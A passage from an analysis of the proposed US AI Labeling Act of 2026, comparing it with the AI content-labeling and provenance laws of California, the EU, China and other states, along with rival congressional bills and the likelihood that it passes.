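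An AI flag is easier to defend than such a warning. The platform would repeat a fact already recorded in the file, which it would have little reason to dispute unless the record was wrong or misleading. The flag could also appear beside a video, without changing the creator's work. A court could reasonably decide either way, but the flag seems more likely to be upheld than the label inside the picture.

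No one can yet judge whether the duty to combat the liar's dividend is constitutional, because that depends on what the FTC recommends. Advice on checking false AI labels would raise few problems. A rule requiring platforms to remove politicians' false claims that a recording was fake would restrict political speech, and courts would probably strike it down.

### The visible label and satire

The Senate bill's embedding requirement makes the label more likely to reach viewers but worsens the constitutional problem, because the notice becomes part of the work. The bill doesn't specify a size, so the FTC could accept a small mark in a corner, which would be far less intrusive than California's text. If the FTC required an "unavoidable" notice, a court would be more likely to find an undue burden.

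A judge applying strict scrutiny might also ask why a film needs a visible label when the bill already provides for hidden metadata and a platform flag. The government could answer that screenshots lose metadata and that private messages carry no flags. That is a good answer for a fake news photograph, but it is less convincing for a feature film or a comedy sketch.

The FTC could use its power over exceptions to exempt satire, and the working group could list satire among the realistic content that needs no label, but neither would have to. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to uphold an overly broad law just because the government promised to enforce it responsibly, so a possible exemption may not help the bill much in court. Letting an agency under the president's control decide which satire is exempt would also be risky. Park objected to similar discretion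 in Hawaii.

The bill's ban on prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before anyone hears it, offers even less protection. It limits only the injunctions courts may issue when the US attorney general sues over tampering. It does not apply to the labeling duties, and the Constitution already restricts prior restraints.

These weaknesses might not invalidate the whole label requirement. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a court should normally strike down an entire law on free-speech grounds only if its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its valid ones. The visible label would have many defensible uses, such as on advertisements and cloned voices in sales calls. A court would likely uphold the requirement for those uses and forbid the government to enforce it against satirists and artists.

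Congress could reduce the risk by letting creators remove the visible label from satire, film and art as long as they kept the hidden data. Hoaxers would then claim that their fakes were satire, so the exemption would need to depend on how someone presented the content to viewers.

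## What has happened where labels are already required

Since September 30, 2026, California has not required AI companies to offer visible labels for satire or any other content. It relies instead on hidden data, which large platforms will have to make available to their users from January 2027.

Warner wants the federal bill to become "the global standard," but other governments acted first. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and rules in California and the European Union (EU) took effect on August 2, 2026. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote California's law, told a television station, "This is now a global standard really because of my bill" (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*).

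Becker is largely right about hidden data, which all three places require. They disagree about visible labels.

| | AI Labeling Act | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies covered | All providers | Anyone who produces a generative system that the public can use in California | Providers of generative systems in the EU | Providers of services to the public in China |
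| Compulsory visible label | Yes, on realistic content; the AI company adds it | No | Yes, on deepfakes and some text; the organization using the AI adds it | Yes, though users can ask for a copy without one |
| Compulsory hidden data | Yes, in realistic content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Platform duties | Flag marked content and keep the data | From January 2027, show users the data and keep it | None in the AI Act's labeling article | Check for marks and label even suspected AI content |
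| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | $5,000 per violation per day | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Depends on other laws |
| Start | Day of enactment | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026; December 2 for marking by older systems | September 1, 2025 |

The federal bill requires hidden data in less content than California law does. For example, California requires it in an AI-generated cartoon that nobody would mistake for human work, but the bill does not. Under California's approach, companies don't have to guess what viewers will believe.

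### Why California dropped visible labels

*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes California's approach as a three-step plan. The state would mark AI-generated content, mark much genuine content too, and have platforms display the marks. Only the first step has begun.

That step comes from SB 942, which the legislature passed in 2024. It requires AI companies to embed a record in images, video and audio that gives the company, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Companies must also provide a free detection tool and let users add a visible label.

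The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), or AB 853, added the other two steps. From January 2027, a platform with more than 2 million monthly users must check the content it distributes for standard provenance data, tell users when the data is available and let them inspect it. The platform may not knowingly strip the data if it is technically able to keep it. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must offer to embed a hidden record in genuine recordings, with the option on by default. The federal bill has no rule for cameras.

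SB 1000 then removed the visible-label option about eight weeks after it took effect. Becker, who also wrote SB 1000, argued that visible labels can imply that "unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect." Experiments partly support that worry. The trade association TechNet, which had opposed AB 853, welcomed the change and called the old labeling requirement "unfeasible." The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED) objected that visible labels are still the most accessible way for consumers to see where content came from.

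This is an awkward precedent for Schatz, because California has given up an optional version of the visible label he wants to make compulsory. But the committee considered the change on June 16, before AI companies had to offer the option, so the state had not learned from experience that visible labels fail. The optional label was also a much weaker measure than the federal one, since someone who wanted to deceive people would leave it off.

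### How California handles small firms, editing tools and open models

SB 1000 also ended the exemption for systems with no more than a million monthly users. The law took effect immediately, according to the enacted text reproduced by CalMatters (2026), so small developers now have the same basic duties as the largest companies, as they would under the federal bill. California does let a company send users to someone else's detection tool, so small firms don't have to build their own.

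California's rule for routine editing is simpler than the federal bill's. It lists "minor modifications" that need no record, such as changing brightness, cropping, resizing and removing background noise from audio. The maker of a photo app can check its features against that list, whereas the federal test depends on how each edit affects a picture's meaning. The list is still imprecise, because cropping someone out of a photograph can change its meaning. CITED also objected to the exception for listed edits.

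The state also has rules for when one company builds on another's model. The original developer must tell licensees about their duties. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the license or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, the developer must tell the state attorney general. The developer does not have to monitor its licensees, which makes the rule manageable but means the developer might never learn of a violation.

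TechNet wanted an exemption for systems sold to businesses, because a developer can't control what its customers' customers make. The final law has no such exemption, but it still gives companies much more guidance than the federal bill, which never defines "provider."

From January 2027, California will also bar websites that host open models from knowingly offering a model for download if it doesn't add the required record. This could make marking the default for people who download models from well-known sites, but people could still switch off the marking on their own copy or download a model elsewhere.

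Systems that are mainly assistive technology, such as AI voices for people with disabilities, are exempt until 2029, when the hidden record will have to identify them as assistive technology. The exemption responds to Disability Rights California, which told the committee that marking this speech could misrepresent a person's own words as synthetic and reveal that the person has a disability. A company that falsely claims the exemption risks a penalty of $50,000 a day. The federal bill has no such exemption, though the FTC could create one.

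### The missing detection tools

In August 2026, Indicator and the digital rights group WITNESS carried out the first independent check on compliance. They examined 13 companies whose web traffic appeared to exceed California's threshold at the time, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and the music generator Suno. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detection tool, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognized all the images its own AI had made.

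That is a poor result, because a company only has to look for a mark that its own AI added. The companies had also known about California's requirement since 2024.

Gonzalez reported in the trade publication Compliance Week that the missing tools seemed to violate both California's law and the EU's. The claim about California's law is convincing for August, but the claim about the EU's is doubtful because systems already on the European market had until December 2 to make their output detectable. Indicator also notes that only the 82 companies that signed the relevant part of an EU code had agreed to build a detector.

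SB 1000 has since made California's rule easier to meet. A company that lacked its own tool in August may now comply by directing users to a suitable outside one, so a repeat of the test would have to count outside tools as well. Companies may also limit access to prevent misuse. Lawsuits filed before the change over conduct that is now legal cannot continue.

California's fines may be too small to make the largest companies comply quickly. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a year-long breach would cost at most about $1.8 million, plus the other side's legal fees. The federal maximum would be more than ten times higher. But in California the state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can all bring cases, so enforcement does not depend on one busy agency. They would also find it much easier to prove that a tool is missing than that a label is badly designed.

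The federal bill gives companies no time to prepare. If large companies were late with a tool they had nearly two years to build, many would probably break a federal visible-label rule on its first day.

### Utah and Washington

Utah's law may have applied to some content before California's did. It covers content created after May 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law. Like California, Utah requires hidden data, makes platforms show it to users and bans them from removing it. Utah also protects AI services and platforms that adopt reasonable safeguards, which California does not. The attorney general can add a $2,500 fee to the civil penalty of $5,000 per violation per day.

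Washington's law will take effect on February 1, 2027, according to Bloomberg Law. FIRE opposed it as a bill. The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) describes the February 2026 version, which covered only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a publicly accessible system built on a very large model. That version exempted systems for business customers and required companies to offer an optional visible label. It would have taken effect in 2028, so the legislature changed at least the start date afterward.

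Because of these laws, a federal hidden-data rule would add less for people in other states. An AI company could try to embed records only for customers in California, Utah and Washington, but embedding them for everyone is simpler. The record then travels with the file, so someone in Ohio can check it too.

### How the European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act makes different parties responsible for the hidden mark and the visible label. The company that provides an AI system must mark its output in a form that software can read. The organization that uses the system to make a deepfake must tell viewers that AI created or altered it. If an advertising agency uses a video generator to make a realistic video of a celebrity, the generator's provider must add the hidden mark and the agency must add the label. Schatz's bill would require the provider to add both.

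Dividing the work this way lets the label fit the use. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, the AI Act requires only a disclosure that does not interfere with the audience's enjoyment, so a comedian could put the notice in the credits instead of showing it during the joke. This would address much of the American free-speech problem. But the EU relies on the publisher to be honest, and the visible-label duty doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a prankster's fake explosion could carry a hidden mark but no visible warning.

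AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs a visible label, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The AI Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, so an ordinary newspaper can usually use AI without a label.

Most of these rules began on August 2, 2026, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed only the hidden-mark duty, and only for systems already on the market. It appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, nine days before the original deadline. The delay ended on December 2, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Existing systems have been under the duty for only a few days, so it is too early to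 judge how well it works.

Companies don't have to go back and mark or label AI-generated images, video and audio from before August 2, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. A lot of unmarked content will therefore stay in circulation, and viewers in Europe cannot treat a missing mark as a sign that a picture is genuine.

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. Its maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million. For small companies, the maximum is whichever is lower, which would be €60,000 for a start-up with €2 million in turnover.

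Enforcement may be uneven across Europe. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside the largest platforms and search engines, while national authorities supervise most others. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that this arrangement will work only if member states appoint those authorities and give them enough resources.

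### What the EU's code of practice has achieved

The EU supplements its law with a voluntary code that explains how to comply. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about half are small or new companies. Regulators checking a signatory's compliance will focus on whether it follows the code, as the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

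The large number of signatures suggests that companies of different sizes think the rules are workable, but it isn't a measure of how many companies comply. Companies also have a good reason to sign early, since they are promised more predictable enforcement.

The code also helped bring the EU and California closer together. The three professors who led the work on marking and detection credited California's law with an "instrumental role" in shaping their rules, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from Senator Josh Becker's office. Becker wrote the law, so the release is not a neutral source, but the two sets of requirements for hidden data are similar enough to make the claim believable.

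The most visible effect on AI companies so far concerns text, which neither California nor Schatz's bill would require them to mark. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their writing to comply with the AI Act, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. A text watermark slightly changes the model's word choices, creating a pattern that readers cannot see. Software can use the pattern to estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a passage. According to Anthropic, the watermark adds no hidden characters, costs nothing extra to generate and does not identify the user.

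Some critics argue that any interference with word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, one of the code's chairs, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters discussed the limit with major providers and set it at about 150 words (200 tokens). Anthropic and Bontcheva both have reasons to defend the scheme, so independent tests of writing quality would be more persuasive. If those tests showed little or no loss of quality, they would weaken the case for leaving text out of the American bill.

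### China's stricter approach

China's labeling measures come closest to Schatz's plan for compulsory visible labels. They require AI services to put noticeable labels on content that could confuse or mislead the public, and to embed hidden data in the file. The measures cover text, and they forbid people to maliciously remove, alter or forge the labels. This ban applies even to people who make no money from removing a label, whom Schatz's bill appears not to cover.

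A user in China can ask an AI company for a copy of AI-generated content without the visible label. The company may agree after making clear that the user is now responsible for labeling it, but it must record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months. This is a practical way to let filmmakers work with unlabeled footage. The rule would be hard to adopt in the United States, where the First Amendment protects anonymous speech and a satirist might reasonably object to being recorded.

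China also requires much more of platforms. They must check files for hidden data and, if they find it, label the content as AI-generated. If the data is missing but the user declares AI use, they must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI.

The last of these rules could cover the screenshot that Schatz's bill would miss. It could also lead to false labels on genuine content, because detectors make mistakes. A "suspected" label conveys that uncertainty better than a flat statement, but it could still discredit a genuine video of police violence. Schatz's bill avoids this risk because it would only require platforms to read existing marks.

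### Cost, evasion and the next tests

Companies that prepared early for California's law have had to redo some of the work. SB 1000 replaced rules that were only weeks old, and Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) warned that many existing compliance measures would need to be reviewed again. Congress could spare companies this repeated work by having the technical standards ready first.

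It is too early to measure evasion under these laws. California's rules barring social networks from stripping hidden data don't begin until January 2027. Indicator's March audit of platforms provides a baseline because it came before any of the August rules applied. A large increase in labeled AI content in a repeat audit in the spring would be good evidence that a legal duty works better than voluntary promises. Little or no change would suggest that the obstacle is technical or that companies don't fear the fines.

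Even good results would not prove that fewer people were being fooled. The FBI's fraud figures for 2026 will not help much, because the American rules applied for only part of the year.

### What the federal bill would add

An AI company that already complies in California and the EU would find the bill's hidden data requirement easier to meet than the rest. The record California requires contains every specific detail that the federal bill names, and a free detection tool would satisfy the bill's rule on cost.

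| Duty in the federal bill | Existing duty in California or the EU | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden data | Both | Little, if federal standards match |
| Detection tool | Free tool in California; detectable output in the EU | Little |
| Visible label | EU only, for the organization using the AI | The AI company would have to add it to all realistic content |
| Chatbot notice | EU, unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI | A notice even when it is obvious |
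| Platform flag | California, from January 2027, must make provenance data available | A clear statement to viewers that AI made or changed the content |
| Tampering ban | Neither has a general ban for users | Lawsuits against people who falsify labels or profit from mislabeled content |

The largest change would be for image generators that now embed only hidden data, which would have to start putting a visible label on the picture. Large platforms would have less to do, since most of the software that reads provenance data to meet California's requirements could also trigger the federal flag.

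California's law already requires hidden marking for any generative system that its residents can use, so a federal law would not extend the requirement to many more companies. Several state chatbot laws also already require some of the notices that a federal law would impose. A federal law would, however, add higher fines and a national enforcer.

Warner's "global standard" would therefore consist mostly of hidden-data rules that California and the EU already share, plus a visible label that neither requires AI companies to add. The extra work for companies and platforms would depend heavily on which formats the NIST working group chose. If it accepted the formats that companies already use for California and the EU, one record could meet all three sets of rules. If it chose a different format, companies would have to embed a second record in the same file, and platforms would have to read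 both.

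## Competing bills in Congress and the prospects of this one

The AI Labeling Act of 2026 is Schatz's second attempt at a labeling law. He introduced the first, S. 2691, in July 2023 with John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, and it never left the Senate Commerce Committee. The new bill is before the same committee, whose senior Democrat has a competing bill.

### What changed after 2023

The 2023 Senate bill was shorter than the new one but covered much more. It required labels wherever AI had materially changed the content's meaning, even if nobody could have mistaken the result for human work. It also required labels on text.

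Dropping text from the labeling requirement means people don't have to label essays and emails they wrote with a chatbot's help, and it avoids a large free-speech fight. But it leaves out the AI-written books and articles that worry the Authors Guild, which supported both versions. It also changes what a chatbot must disclose. The 2023 bill required a hard-to-remove label on the chatbot's text, which might have stayed when someone pasted an answer into a forum. The 2026 bill requires only a notice that identifies the chatbot to the person using it.

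The new bill covers only content that people would not realize is AI-generated. This limit makes the bill easier to defend in court, but companies would have to guess which content will fool viewers.

The sponsors also removed the definition of "clear and conspicuous," which had listed seven criteria, including that the disclosure be unavoidable, and let the FTC add more. Without that definition, the FTC has more freedom to accept a modest label that a court would allow. It could also accept a label that hardly anyone notices, and critics would find little in the bill to cite against that decision.

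The 2023 bill would have required AI developers to make users promise by contract not to remove labels, have them certify that they would not, and end their access if there was reason to believe they had removed one. Businesses that licensed a developer's system would have had to do the same with their own users. These rules would have covered an unpaid hoaxer who crops out a label, whom the 2026 bill's tampering ban seems to miss. The 2023 bill also explicitly gave duties to both developers and licensees, whereas the 2026 bill does not define "provider".

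There were good reasons to drop the contract rules, though. A developer cannot end access to a model that someone has already downloaded, and a company required to act on suspicion might cut off innocent customers. The 2026 bill replaces enforcement by companies with lawsuits, which give the accused a hearing but will be brought against far fewer people.

The most valuable addition is the duties for large platforms. The 2023 bill directed its working group to help platforms identify AI-generated content but placed no requirements on the platforms themselves. Audits have found platforms stripping or ignoring the data they receive, so a law covering only AI companies would have left many labels unseen. The drawback is that these duties give some of the country's largest companies a reason to oppose the bill.

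### The rival bills

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, sponsors the COPIED Act (S. 1396). According to Bloomberg Law, it would require standards for provenance information and tools for detecting it. The FTC, states and content owners could take action against people who tamper with that information. Content owners' power to act matters most to artists and photographers, who could not sue under Schatz's bill if someone falsified a label on their work.

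The closest House counterpart is the *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, reintroduced it on April 24 with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and James Moylan, a Republican from Guam (S&P Global, 2026). It is separate from her draft on chatbots. The table compares the act with Schatz's two bills.

| | Schatz and Kennedy, 2023 | AI Labeling Act of 2026 | Foushee's bill |
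|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, video, audio and text whose meaning AI has changed | Realistic images, video and audio whose meaning AI has changed | All images, video and audio that AI created or substantially modified |
| Visible label from the AI company | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Hidden data | Yes, except in text | Yes | Yes |
| Platform duties | None | Flag marked content and keep the data | Show users the disclosure and keep it |
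| Response to label removal | AI companies end the user's access | Lawsuits in some cases | AI companies take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Chatbots | Label on the text they write | Notice that the system is a chatbot | No rule |
| Start | Enactment | Enactment | 90 days after FTC rules take effect |

Foushee's bill avoids several problems in Schatz's. Its disclosure can be invisible, so a comedian's parody would not need a notice on the screen. Companies would not have to judge whether a picture looks real. The duties fall on whoever "makes available to users" an AI application, so a greeting-card app that runs on another company's model would clearly be responsible. Foushee's bill also opens with findings about the harm deepfakes do, including the fake Pentagon explosion, an imitation of Tom Hanks advertising a dental plan and robocalls in Joe Biden's voice. Schatz's bill has no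 such findings for its defenders to cite in court.

The drawback is a long wait. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, and the duties would begin 90 days after those rules took effect. S&P Global estimates that nothing would be binding for at least two and a half years, although the FTC could finish early. Image generators will have changed a great deal by then. Schatz's bill has the opposite problem because it would bind companies before the standards exist.

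The two bills would also cover different platforms. Foushee's threshold is $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users in at least three of the previous 12 months. Only her bill would cover a site with two million users and $60 million in revenue, while only Schatz's would cover one with 12 million American users and $20 million in revenue.

Adobe, which sells AI image tools, endorsed Foushee's bill, but no AI company endorsed Schatz's when he announced it. The Authors Guild, the Society of Composers and Lyricists, and the American Society for Collective Rights Licensing endorsed both, which suggests that creators' groups, at least, do not treat the bills as competitors.

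A week after Schatz introduced his bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ), Tom Kean Jr. (R-NJ), and Sam Liccardo (D-CA) announced their much simpler Spot the Fakes Act. *Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Legislation to Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes a single requirement, that all AI-generated content carry a label in its metadata. The FTC and NIST would set the format, and the FTC would enforce it.

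This bill would probably be the easiest of these for companies to follow, and it raises few free-speech problems. It would also be the easiest to get around. The announcement mentions no requirement that platforms keep or display the label, so many labels would probably disappear on upload.

The REAL Act is even narrower because it covers only AI-generated content from federal agencies. The government can label its own material without compelling anyone else to speak, but the bill would not affect scammers and hoaxers.

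### The fight over state laws

Many technology companies want Congress to preempt state AI laws, which means replacing them with one national rule. Schatz's bill has no preemption clause, and that omission may affect its chances of passing more than any of its labeling provisions.

Without such a clause, a federal law normally displaces a state law only if companies cannot obey both or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. California's labeling law would probably survive, because a company can embed the data California requires and add the visible label Schatz wants, and neither measure forbids doing both. The U.S. Senate text also contains a small sign that the drafters expected state enforcement to continue. Its part on tampering suits says that "nothing in this subsection" stops authorized state officials from pursuing violations of state law in state courts.

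The bill's safe harbor would not protect companies from state laws. Even if a company followed an FTC-approved standard, a California prosecutor could still sue it for breaking California's law. The bill would therefore add another set of rules to those in California, Utah and Washington. Connecticut has also enacted a law on preserving provenance data, and Arizona and Ohio were considering bills in June, Bloomberg Law reported.

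The Trump administration wants fewer state AI rules. In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, and a month later he issued an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" one, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). In March 2026 the administration called on Congress to stop states from enforcing certain AI safety and discrimination rules. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that the tech industry praised the proposal, while lawmakers in states with leading AI laws criticized it. States kept legislating anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

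The most serious attempt at a bargain came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released a draft of their Great American AI Act on June 4. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would not block state laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

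Labeling is hard to classify as either development or use. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists part of SB 942, California's labeling law, among the laws the draft would override. NIST would develop voluntary standards "in lieu of government-mandated content provenance requirements." But according to the same document, states could still regulate the distribution and offering of AI products. A mark goes into a picture when a customer uses the finished product, so California could argue that its rule concerns deployment and should survive. The draft's sponsors plainly intended to override the rule, and a court would have to decide.

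The draft would replace part of an existing state labeling requirement with a voluntary standard, while Schatz's bill would keep the state requirement and add a mandatory federal one.

The draft met immediate opposition. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling," Roll Call reported. His group had already begun running ads against it in Trahan's home state. The House Democrats' commission on AI, which Gottheimer co-chairs, also criticized the draft, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

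In July House members introduced a separate bill based on one part of the draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed every federal move toward preemption since December 2025 and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, which is why the industry keeps returning to it.

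In June the White House also offered to back the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on voice and likeness rights, and federal age checks if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Labels were not among those three measures. Adding a preemption clause to Schatz's bill might get it into such a deal, and would give AI companies a reason to support it.

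Overriding state laws like California's would leave the FTC as the only enforcer of hidden marking, because states could not enforce the bill's labeling duties. California's rules for cameras and for websites that host open models might disappear too, and the bill has nothing to replace them. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would let state attorneys general help enforce its federal safety rules, and Schatz could adopt the same approach for labels.

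### The chances of passage

The bill has almost no chance of becoming law before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Sponsors sometimes attach a stalled bill to a larger one in the last weeks of a session, but there is no sign anyone is trying to do that with this bill.

Similar bills have a poor record. Bloomberg Law reported that, as of June, neither chamber had considered any bill on AI-generated images except those about sexual abuse. Trump signed one of these, the Take It Down Act, in May 2025, but another, which would let victims sue the creators of sexual deepfakes, passed the Senate in January 2026 and was then pending in the House. Constantin (2026) judged in *Congress's AI bill pile-up* that almost none of the AI bills introduced around the start of July, including one on metadata labels, were likely to pass.

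The bill's odds improve in January, when Democrats will control both houses, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Schatz will probably be majority whip, the senator who rounds up the party's votes, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. The law firm adds that seniority usually matters most in choosing committee chairs. By that custom, Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's ranking Democrat, would become its chair.

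Cantwell's interest in provenance makes a hearing on labels more likely, but she has little reason to put Schatz's bill ahead of her own COPIED Act. Merging the two is an obvious solution, because Schatz's bill has the detailed duties for AI companies and platforms, while Cantwell's gives content owners a remedy that his lacks.

It is less certain that Schatz will use his new influence to push for labels. He and Warner pushed for the AI safety bill in the fall. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September he also joined Chris Coons, Katie Britt and James Lankford on a bill that would make certain AI companies disclose more and have the FTC enforce the requirement. When Grube interviewed him soon afterward, Schatz talked about AI agents that were already causing harm and the risk of catastrophe. Given those worries, he could reasonably treat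 labels as secondary.

None of the three sponsors appears to have said publicly whether they will reintroduce the bill. Schatz has revived it once already, introducing the current version almost 18 months after the 2023 version lapsed in January 2025.

A reintroduced bill would still need some Republican votes. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Curtis's support helps with that. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). But Trump signed the Take It Down Act, so he does not reject every federal rule on AI content.

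In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. If Congress does pass one, the hidden data requirement is the part of Schatz's bill most likely to be included. Foushee's bill and the Spot the Fakes Act both contain the requirement, and California already imposes it on large AI companies. The compulsory visible label has far less support in Congress and would be harder to defend in court, so it would be the easiest part to give up in a negotiation.
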